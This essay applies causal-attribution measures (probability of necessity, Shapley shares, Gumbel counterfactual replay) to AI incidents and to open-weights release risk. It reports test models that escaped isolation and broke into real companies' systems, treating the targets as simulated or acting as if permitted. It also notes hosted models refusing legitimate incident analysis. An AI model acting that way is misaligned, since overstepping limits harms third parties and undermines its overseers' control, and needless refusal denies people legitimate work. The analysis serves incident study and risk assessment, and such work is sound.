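Switching off layers changes PS but not PN. With no filter and no monitor, PS for an isolation failure rises from 0.02 to 1 in runs where a model sets out to attack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. PS for a failure of that layer shows how dangerous this was, but PN does not, because it would have been 1 with any number of layers behind it.

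Over all runs, PS for the open connection also depends on p1, the rate at which connected models attack somebody. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model did. Dividing six by 141,006 doesn't give p1, because the denominator should be the number of runs that had an open connection, not the number searched.

If an inquiry does want to assign shares, it can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. If the three layers fail one by one, only the last failure causes harm, whatever the order. Each layer comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a one-third share. Quilcaille and colleagues use the same rule to average over two fossil-fuel producers.

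*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the rule to the steps of a single AI run. When a failure requires two steps to go wrong, testing each step with the other held wrong makes both look fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2. Testing each step while the model redoes the other makes both look almost irrelevant. The Shapley value gives each step half of the effect. In an artificial case with a known total effect of 0.91, Shah's method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0.

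These shares add up correctly, but they depend on how the factors are listed. If an inquiry counts the company's missing monitor and the contractor's missing monitor as separate layers, there are four layers with a quarter each. Monitoring then accounts for half the harm instead of a third. A contractor could therefore shrink its share for the open connection by naming more safeguards that the company lacked. The rule also gives equal shares to an accident and a deliberate choice.

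Missing safeguards make this worse because the list of them is endless. Anthropic reports that the models got in by basic means such as weak passwords, so stronger passwords at the companies they attacked might have prevented some of the harm. PN for a weak password could be as high as PN for the open connection, yet few people would blame the two equally. An inquiry first has to decide which safeguards someone had a duty to provide. It can then use PN to judge whether the missing ones mattered.

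### A change of diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told they had no internet access and arguably had reason to think everything they found was simulated. In August, Anthropic described an operational failure and two alignment problems. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and accepted harm to others in pursuit of a narrow task. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause.

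PN for the open connection was 1 throughout. So was PN for the models' willingness to attack, because a model that kept to its intended targets would have harmed nobody even with an open connection. PN therefore supports both the July and September diagnoses without ranking them. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of AI failures, has the same limitation. It counts a diagnosis as right if correcting the faulty step makes the replay succeed, and when two faults are both necessary for the failure, correcting either one is enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the same facts but emphasises another necessary cause, the way AI companies buy tests from outside suppliers.

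Replays contributed to the change by testing why the models attacked. According to the July account, Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the real internet for a simulation. If it made that mistake for lack of evidence, better evidence should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which the model remarked that they might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it went ahead with its plan in about 45 percent of replays with or without those signs, so the FAR for the missing evidence is about 0, as in AISI's replays.

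Telling the model explicitly that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, which gives a FAR of 1 for the missing statement. But in 22 percent of the replays it still searched for a simulated way to do the same thing, so poor information was not the only cause of the false belief. When Anthropic showed the run's outputs one at a time to other copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion at about 1 percent of its actions.

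Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but acted as if it had permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model contacted the company's system from 69 percent to 23 percent, so the FAR for the missing banner is 1 − 0.23/0.69 = 0.67. If reading pages or data does not count as harm, the rates are 20.8 percent without the banner and 2.1 percent with it, and the FAR is 0.90. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped all contact.

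These results make the September diagnosis a more convincing account of the models than the July one, but the open connection was still just as necessary. The difference between the diagnoses matters more for prevention. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the true rates are probably lower. If the ordering holds outside the simulation, replacing Mythos 5 would reduce PS for the next isolation failure by more than half, while PN for that failure would still be 1.

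### A reminder that wears off

Oversight also comes in degrees. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to its harmful actions, adding a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The message's effect depended on how many turns the model had taken since receiving it. The probability of continuing is p1 without the message and p0 with it. No replay without the message stopped, so p1 is 1.

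| Age of the reminder | Replays that stopped | p0 | FAR for having no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| One turn | 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Two turns | 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Three turns | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

PN equals the FAR in every row because p1 is 1. The absence of a reminder has no single PN because the value depends on how recent the imagined reminder would have been, so an inquiry has to specify this. One can also treat the reminder's age as the factor. A reminder three turns old has a FAR of 1 − 0.10/0.60 = 0.83 compared with a fresh one, so most of the replays that continued despite the old reminder would have stopped after a fresh one.

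All the rates are multiples of 5 percent, as they would be with 20 replays in each row. If so, the true rate for a fresh reminder could be between about 70 and 97 percent, and the decline from 55 to 40 percent could be chance. The evidence for the drop after the first turn is stronger, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction, as a kind of momentum.

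The figure of 0.40 does not apply to the limits missing from the original instructions. Mythos 5 took more than 60 actions before it settled on its plan, so limits stated at the start would have been far more than three turns old by then. But they would also have come before the model had a plan to persist with. Only replays from the beginning could show which of these differences matters more.

Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, then replayed the run from the moment the model found its target gone. The model gave up within four turns in every replay. If it would have gone on to attack without that option, the option's absence has a PN of 1, as do the open connection and the missing filters.

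### The run that stopped

In its July report, Anthropic noted that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop when it recognised a real target. This fitted the idea that more advanced models respond better, though Anthropic warned against concluding much from three cases. It later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, for up to 10 actions at a time, and the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

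The model never stopped when the company name was fictitious instead of real. If stopping is the event and the real name is the factor, p1 is 0.055 and p0 is 0. PN is then 1 and PS is 0.055, so the real name was necessary for the model to stop but rarely sufficient. When the researchers inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, the model stopped every time.

Despite the low rate, the model might still have stopped eventually. If each stretch of 10 actions gave it a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the probability that it would stop within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945^10 = 0.43, and within 400 actions it would be 0.90. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

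These percentages describe what the model tends to do from that point, not what this particular run would have done if something had been different. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure, the sampler, draws one at random. A replay makes new draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that changing a model and running it again yields only new, unrelated samples. To find out what the original run would have done, one has to change the record but keep the randomness behind the original draws.

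Rerunning also makes it harder to find the decisive step. When Shah reruns one step, the model makes all the later random choices again too, so an unimportant early step can seem to matter because a crucial later choice came out differently. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which rerunning still changes the outcome.

### Keeping the luck the same

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a way of keeping the luck fixed, which they tested on simulated hospital patients. It uses a known method of random sampling. For each option, draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and convert it into a noise value g = −log(−log u), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Then choose the option with the largest value of

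log(probability) + g

This selects each option with exactly its assigned probability. All the randomness is in the noise values, so one can keep them fixed, change the probabilities and see which option is selected.

Suppose a model at a decisive moment has only two possible tokens, "stop" and "continue", with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The noise happens to be 1.9 for "stop" and 0.2 for "continue". Now suppose the company's name had been harder to recognise, and that this lowered the probability of "stop" to 0.1.

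| | "Stop" | "Continue" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | log 0.2 + 1.9 = 0.29 | log 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.02 | Stop |
| Changed record | log 0.1 + 1.9 = −0.40 | log 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.09 | Continue |

If the name had not been recognisable and the random noise had stayed the same, this run would have continued, so the recognisable name was necessary for it to stop. If the noise for "stop" had been 2.5, the run would have stopped with or without a recognisable name. Rerunning the changed record would show only that the model continues 90 percent of the time.

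If nobody recorded the noise, one can still infer its probable distribution from the fact that the model stopped. Of 1,000 runs with the original record, 200 stop. With the changed record and the same noise, 100 of those 200 still stop and no others do. PN for the recognisable name is 0.5, the same as the FAR, 1 − 0.1/0.2. The two match because the method implies monotonicity when there are two options, as Oberst and Sontag prove. If the noise with the changed record were independent of the noise with the original, PN would be 0.9.

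Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this into the samplers of two language models. They store the state of the random-number generator at each step and regenerate the noise when they need it, which avoids storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Reusing an ordinary random seed is not enough, because a change to the record can alter the number of tokens and shift every later draw. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise afterwards from the text, which yields a range of possible outcomes instead of one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the technique to produce altered versions of students' writing.

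### What the method assumes

The Gumbel rule is one of many that give the same probabilities. Another rule could draw one number uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose "stop" if the number is below 0.2 with the original record, or above 0.9 with the changed one. The probabilities of stopping are still 0.2 and 0.1, but no run that stopped with the original record would have stopped with the changed one, so PN is 1. As with Pearl's two bookmakers, we cannot distinguish the rules by counting outcomes. The two rules give the lowest and highest values of PN that Tian and Pearl's bounds allow here, 0.5 and 1.

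Oberst and Sontag defend their choice with a principle they call counterfactual stability. If an option won in the original world, a different option can win in the changed world only if its probability has risen relative to the winner's. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) objects that this principle needs support from knowledge of the subject, and that other mechanisms satisfy it too. It recommends calculating bounds over all of them. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021) proposes a wider family of mechanisms and selects the one that gives the least variable estimates. Low variance is convenient, but it is not evidence that the chosen mechanism is the true one.

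The objection is weaker for AI models than for patients. Nobody can inspect the mechanism that determined whether a patient lived, but a sampler is software that its developer can inspect. If the developer builds it on the Gumbel rule and keeps the random-number states, the rule is a fact about the system. If the sampler works differently, the Gumbel answer describes a system that did not exist. The actual sampler's answer might not be very meaningful either, since it could depend on the order in which the software lists the tokens.

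Stability holds for one token at a time, so a change that makes stopping more likely overall could still lead a particular run to continue because an earlier word was different. Chatzi and colleagues changed the name of a captain in a short story from Lyra to Maeve and kept the noise the same. The new story began like the old one but soon diverged, and it ended happily instead of sadly. The research model took over 1,300 actions, and after an early divergence the stored noise would apply to sentences that the original run never contained. A recorded random state also doesn't capture chance events in the outside world.

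Even an exact repeat can be difficult. Shah points out that models on shared servers can give different results for the same input, because of small rounding differences that depend on what else the servers are processing. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

A token can also mean something different in the changed world. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the changed world it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Keeping the token noise fixed makes option 2 more likely, even though the original choice was cautious. They propose carrying over the meaning of the action, here caution, and then finding actions that fit it. This requires only samples from the model, not its internal probabilities, but someone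 has to define the categories. For the research model, "stops attacking a company it knows to be real" and "stops attacking this company" would both describe what happened, but they could lead to different conclusions about what would have happened with another target.

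## The release of an open-weights model

During the test incidents, the developers controlled their models and could replay them, replace them or switch them off. In an open-weights release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Suppose an attacker uses such a model to break into a company's network. If the company blames the release, the developer can respond, as an oil producer might in the climate cases, that someone else would have supplied the same thing.

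### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, based a method of risk assessment on this answer. They defined marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but so may a public website. They examined seven studies of dangers such as phishing, disinformation and bioweapons, and judged six of the analyses incomplete.

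Marginal risk is p1 − p0, where p1 is the probability of the harm with the release and p0 is the probability without it. Suppose attackers using model A break into 100 of 10,000 companies in a year, and 80 of these break-ins would have happened even if the developer had withheld A. Then p1 is 0.01, p0 is 0.008 and the marginal risk is 0.002. Dividing the marginal risk by p1 gives the FAR, 0.2. If the release never prevents a break-in, PN is also 0.2 and PNS equals the marginal risk.

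A regulator weighing the release's harms against its benefits needs the difference, which gives the number of extra break-ins to expect, while a court dealing with one break-in needs the ratio. If break-ins were ten times as common both with and without the release, the marginal risk would be ten times as high, but the FAR would still be 0.2.

Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparisons with hypothetical alternatives. The developer of A might have kept the model private, or offered it as a hosted service, running it on the company's own computers behind safeguards. Attackers sometimes bypass such safeguards, so p0 would be higher with a hosted service than with no release.

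### Attackers who would have switched

The figure of 80 could arise because 80 percent of the attackers would have switched to an equally good model and the rest would have given up. If all of them would have switched, PN is 0 for the release of A and for the release of any other model an attacker might have used. These PNs add up to 0 even though, if the attackers could do nothing without AI, none of the break-ins would have happened without any of the releases. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the PNs of three jointly necessary failures added up to 3.

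The answer depends on which releases we suppose were withheld, and for how long. For the delays in the table, we assume that a quarter of the companies would have fixed the weakness within the extra year, and that attackers without a model would have waited for one.

| Imagined alternative | Break-ins that still happen, out of 100 | PN |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds A; 80 percent switch | 80 | 0.2 |
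| Developer withholds A; everyone switches | 100 | 0 |
| All developers withhold comparable models | 0 | 1 |
| A comes out a year later; 80 percent switch; harm counted for one year | 80 | 0.2 |
| The same delay, with harm counted for three years | 95 | 0.05 |
| All comparable models come out a year later; harm counted for three years | 75 | 0.25 |

When only A is late, 20 attackers wait for it and 15 of them still find the weakness unfixed. The delay prevents five break-ins and postpones 15. Counting harm for only one year treats the postponed break-ins as prevented. That may be fair to a company that gains a year of safety, but it exaggerates the delay's lasting effect.

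One developer delaying a release achieves little if rivals are close behind. According to Lawfare, the open model Kimi 2.5, released in late January, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with closed models from the previous November and December. But it was worse at finding and exploiting weaknesses, so attackers who needed that ability did not yet have an equal substitute.

Small differences in quality between models change PN. If only 60 of the 80 attackers who switched would have succeeded with their second choice, 60 break-ins remain and PN for the release of A rises to 0.4. PN also depends on what an inquiry knows about the particular attacker. It is close to 0 if he already had an equally good model on his computer, and close to 1 if his tools worked only with A.

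The release of A may have led to the release of the substitutes. Suppose they all come from one rival, which had an even chance of keeping its model private if A had stayed private. The expected number of break-ins without A is then 0.5 × 80 = 40, and PN is 0.6 instead of 0.2. A developer who says that somebody else would have released a similar model is making a claim about competitors' decisions, and capability tests provide no evidence for it.

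### Remedies for overdetermination

Many people find it hard to accept that the release of model A had nothing to do with a break-in if the attacker used A. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to count an event as a cause even if something else would have had the same effect without it. To compare them, suppose the attacker used A and four equally good models, B to E, were also available.

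American courts developed the substantial-factor test partly for fires that merge. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a railway engine's fire joined other fires before burning the plaintiff's property. The court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fires would have done the same damage. Under this test, the release of A counts as a cause if A carried out much of the break-in, and hardly counts if A only corrected the spelling in a phishing email. The test's weakness is that "substantial" has no exact meaning, so two juries could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

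The NESS test is more precise. Richard Wright gave it this name in 1985, developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, that is, a set of conditions actually present and together enough to produce the harm. One such set contains the release of A, the attacker's decision to run it and the weakness in the company's network. Without the release the set is no longer sufficient, so the release is a cause. The release of B is not a cause, because it could have produced the harm only if somebody had run B, and nobody did. But the test doesn't measure degrees of causation, so the attacker's electricity supply counts as a cause just as the release does.

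Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation gives the same verdict by holding some facts fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everybody else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway, so her gender fails the but-for test. Halpern's method holds fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have got the loan, so her gender caused the rejection.

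Model B is like the credit check that never took place. If we hold fixed the fact that the attacker did not run B, C, D or E, and then remove A, there is no break-in, so the release of A is an actual cause. This test relies on an odd scenario in which a determined attacker loses his favourite tool and leaves four equally good ones untouched. It identifies which model did the damage, but not what would have happened if the developer had withheld A.

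### Degrees of responsibility

In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a numerical measure of actual causation. They defined a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts we have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. If the attacker had run A and B side by side and each had produced a working attack, we would have to remove B's attack before A's made any difference, and vice versa. So k is 1 and each model has a responsibility of 1/2. If all five models had run side by side and produced working attacks, each would have a responsibility of 1/5.

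When the attacker ran only A, the models' responsibility depends on what the analyst includes. If the analyst lists only which models were available, we have to remove four of them before the break-in depends on A. Each model then has a responsibility of 1/5, including the four that nobody ran. If the analyst also records which model the attacker ran, we can hold fixed that the attacker did not run the other four. The break-in then depends on A without any changes, so k is 0, A has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none. A developer can therefore reduce its responsibility by pointing to the other available models only if the analyst uses the first description.

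Urbaniak and colleagues combine actual causation with Pearl's measures. Halpern's definition is satisfied if the outcome depends on the cause under at least one permissible choice of facts to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over many choices, with weights that the analyst sets, and ask about both necessity and sufficiency. We can apply a simplified version of their necessity question to the earlier case, where 80 percent of attackers would switch, by giving two choices equal weight. If we hold fixed that the other models went unused, A is necessary with probability 1. If we let attackers switch, that probability is 0.2. The average is 0.6.

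They prove that, under certain conditions, their score is positive exactly when the factor is an actual cause. The release of A would therefore keep a positive score even if every attacker would have switched, but the size of that score depends on the weights used to calculate it. In the simplified example, a weight of 0.1 on holding the unused models fixed gives a score of 0.28, and a weight of 0.9 gives 0.92. A developer's expert and a victim's expert could therefore report very different scores even if they agreed on all the facts.

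Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, look for minimal sets of factors whose removal prevents a failure. In their example, a simulated self-driving car crashes on a track with numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. For the break-in, one such set consists of all five models, since the attacker could use any model that remained. Another contains only the weakness in the company's network. The method lists both sets, and an inquiry must then decide whether five developers or one network administrator should have acted differently.

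### The case for the plain answer

The but-for test still works here, because someone deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what the decision will change. If every attacker would have switched, withholding A would not have saved any of the 100 companies, and PN is therefore 0. A test of actual causation gives a different verdict only by considering a case in which attackers refuse to switch, which the developer could not have brought about.

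A PN of 0 for each release is consistent with a PN of 1 for all of them together, because the two values concern different decisions by different people. One developer could not have prevented the break-ins alone, but a rule covering all five could have. The plain test gives the right answer in both cases once somebody has specified the decision. It requires no weights, and in principle one can check the answer by observing what attackers do when a model becomes unavailable.

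The plain answer seems to me the right one for deciding whether to release a model, but it is less satisfactory for assigning blame, because each of the five developers can truthfully say that any of the other four models would have been enough. A court could first find that PN for the whole group of releases is 1, and then divide the responsibility by another rule. The Shapley value would give each developer a fifth, since any one model is enough and each comes first in a fifth of the possible orders. Under the NESS test, the developer of A alone would be responsible. The choice between these rules depends on what developers owe the public, which a more refined measure of causation won't settle.

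### Open models that help defenders

The calculations so far assume that releasing a model never prevents a break-in. This is doubtful, because defenders use open models too. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, used a Chinese open model to detect a July 2026 intrusion and understand its scope.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports only the second part of that report. It doesn't name the language model used by the monitoring system that detected the intrusion. The company's investigators then tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead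 of the usual days, and no attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company.

Hugging Face did not know at the time which model the attacker had used. *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* (2026) attributes the attack to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If that is right, withholding every open-weights model would not have stopped the attack but would have slowed the response.

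The analysis identified the credentials the attacker had touched, which presumably helped the company decide which to replace. How much further damage it prevented is unknown. Hugging Face could probably have used another open model instead of GLM-5.2, so PN for the release of GLM-5.2 as a cause of the fast analysis is low. PN for open models as a group is much higher, because the hosted models had refused the work.

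Once a release can both cause and prevent break-ins, a marginal risk of zero no longer shows that it harmed nobody. Suppose attackers break into 100 of 10,000 companies whether or not the developer releases A, so that p1 = p0 = 0.01. All of these divisions fit those figures:

| Companies | Release changes nothing | Release swaps half the victims | Release swaps all the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
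| Broken into either way | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Broken into only with the release | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Broken into only without it | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Safe either way | 9,900 | 9,850 | 9,800 |
| PN | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PS | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

PN can take any value from 0 to 1, as Tian and Pearl's bounds also imply. In the right-hand column, the release caused the loss of each of the 100 victims and protected 100 other companies. The columns look the same to a regulator who counts only break-ins, but they differ greatly for a victim who sues, because a benefit to another company doesn't compensate the victim.

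As in the oversight example, dividing the cases into groups narrows the range of possible values for PN. Suppose 5,000 of the companies have security teams and the other 5,000 do not. The release reduces break-ins from 70 to 20 in the first group and raises them from 30 to 80 in the second. The total is still 100 with or without the release, but at least 50 of the 80 break-ins at companies without a team would not have happened without it. PN is therefore at least 0.63 for a victim in that group. A release with no marginal risk overall may have shifted risk from well-defended companies to poorly defended ones.

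### Evidence about capability

Real figures for p1 and p0 are scarce, and most of the evidence concerns what models can do, not how often people use them to do harm. In 2025 OpenAI studied the worst that attackers might do with gpt-oss, an open-weights model it was about to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They also trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which reduced its ability only slightly.

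They then compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, the modified gpt-oss generally beat the other open models, but by small margins. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored on average about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. It scored below o3 on almost every biology test that OpenAI ran itself. In cybersecurity, it never did better than o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, so those results cannot reveal a difference between p1 and p0.

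Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small. Their comparison probably overstated the advantage of gpt-oss, because they did not give the competing models the same extra training. But attackers might find better training methods than theirs, which would raise p1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests omitted two substitutes that were available by the time of the release. A difference of a few points on a test could also correspond to almost any change in the probability of an attack.

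### Uplift trials

Trials with human participants come closer to measuring p1 and p0. They measure "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models and the internet, or the internet alone, during 39 sessions over eight weeks. The models' safety filters were switched off.

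Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The relative risk is 0.79, so the FAR is below zero and sets no useful lower limit on PN. But the 95 percent interval for the relative risk runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and at the upper end the FAR would be 0.62. With so few completions, a trial of this size would fail to detect a real doubling of the completion rate more than half the time. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a roughly 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a wide range that included no effect.

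Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and problems to work on at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If we read this as a relative risk, AI was necessary for at least 1 − 1/4.16 = 76 percent of the correct answers in the group that had it. An attack also requires physical work, so we cannot use this figure as the share of attacks that depend on AI.

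Wrong advice from the models may explain part of the gap between the trials. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so the 5.2 percent completion rate is probably too low for people using current models.

The control groups in both trials had no AI at all, which corresponds to the row of the table where all developers withhold comparable models. Neither trial therefore measures the marginal risk of one release among many, which would require a control group with the best substitute. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial that found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. As a rough comparison,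 if these were relative risks, the FAR for Opus 4 would be 0.60 compared with no AI, but only 1 − 1.70/2.53 = 0.33 compared with Sonnet 4.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial meant to judge the marginal risk of releasing its Beam model. The company compared the plans of novices using Beam with those of novices using Kimi K3, which was already available. This is the right kind of comparison for marginal risk. The Beam group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and one participant's unusual result had a large influence. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but comparing the two models cannot establish that by itself, since both might help equally.

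The trials also provide evidence on whether hosted models can adequately substitute for open ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If attackers found it as easy, many who used an open model could have succeeded with a hosted one, and PN for the open release would be low.

### Attacks with cheap open models

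There is evidence of actual misuse in cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

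The NCSC names both the open models and a substitute for them, but gives no figures for how many attackers use each or would switch. The rise since September doesn't provide p1 and p0 either, because the hacking software spread during the same period.

According to the agency, the tools give typical attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. Some attacks might still not have happened without AI, because an attacker who could have broken into a network by hand might not have thought it worth the trouble. Suppose an attacker would break into 10 companies by hand and breaks into 100 with a cheap model. PN for the availability of such models is 0.9, even though he had the skill to break into any of the 100 by hand. Tests of capability miss this effect because they measure whether someone can succeed at a task, not how often he would attempt it given the effort and money required.

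The agency also believes that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. PN for poor security is therefore high in these cases, whatever PN is for the models. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has warned separately that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. If so, p1 is greater than p0 for AI as a whole, but this doesn't show how much any one open model contributes.

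### Should marginal risk decide releases?

The main argument for marginal risk is that it keeps people from blaming a model for dangers that would exist without it and requires them to be specific about the danger. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software weaknesses, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made them much easier to produce and developers could not enforce safeguards. A single verdict on open models would have hidden this difference. Comparing open models with hosted ones also means examining how well the safeguards on hosted models work rather than assuming they do.

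But many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten successive releases each multiply the probability of a particular disaster by 1.1. The FAR for each release, compared with the situation just before it, is 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.09. Together the releases multiply the probability by about 2.6, so the FAR for the whole series is about 0.61. Each developer could report a small marginal risk while the total risk more than doubled. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk, meaning the overall level of danger, as well as marginal risk.

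OpenAI considered both absolute and marginal risk before releasing gpt-oss. On absolute risk, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even after hostile retraining the model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity. On marginal risk, it reports that on most biology tests another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. If a rival had already released a model above the "High" level, an equally capable one could have passed the marginal test while failing the absolute one.

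Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the risks with the benefits or include what people lose if the developer withholds the model, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. A low estimate may also reflect weak evidence. A developer who finds no significant difference in a small trial has not shown that the difference is small, as the wide interval in Hong and colleagues' trial illustrates.

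I think the strongest objection is that a developer cannot take back an open-weights release, whereas the substitutes that make its marginal risk look low may disappear. Suppose 80 percent of attackers could switch to hosted models this year because those models have weak safeguards, so PN for the open release is 0.2. If the hosted services improve their safeguards so that only 30 percent could switch next year, PN for a successful attack with the open model rises to 0.7. Later open releases could lower PN again by providing new substitutes. A developer therefore has to estimate p1 and p0 over the whole period in which people are likely to use the model, not only against the competitors available on the day of release.

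## A catastrophe that has not happened

A developer weighing an open-weights release can count break-ins, run trials and watch what attackers do when a model becomes unavailable, but can do none of this for an event that kills a large part of humanity. AI has never caused such an event, so there are no frequencies to compare, and nobody can restart the world from a recorded point as AISI restarted Mythos 5. Extinction would also leave nobody to hold an inquiry, so a PN for it is useful only if estimated beforehand.

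The definitions still apply to a catastrophe that has not happened. If the factor is weak oversight of advanced AI, p1 is the probability of a catastrophe by a given date with weak oversight, and p0 is the probability with strong oversight. But both probabilities are now somebody's beliefs, based on expert forecasts, models that multiply the probabilities of the steps towards a disaster, or simulations.

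### Asking experts for both numbers

The most direct method is to ask people how likely the catastrophe is under each condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. Respondents estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe under slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers and the FAR and difference calculated from them.

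| Catastrophe by | Slow progress (p0) | Rapid progress (p1) | FAR | p1 − p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 0.80 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 0.80 | 8 points |

The FAR is highest for 2030, when rapid progress has added the least risk.

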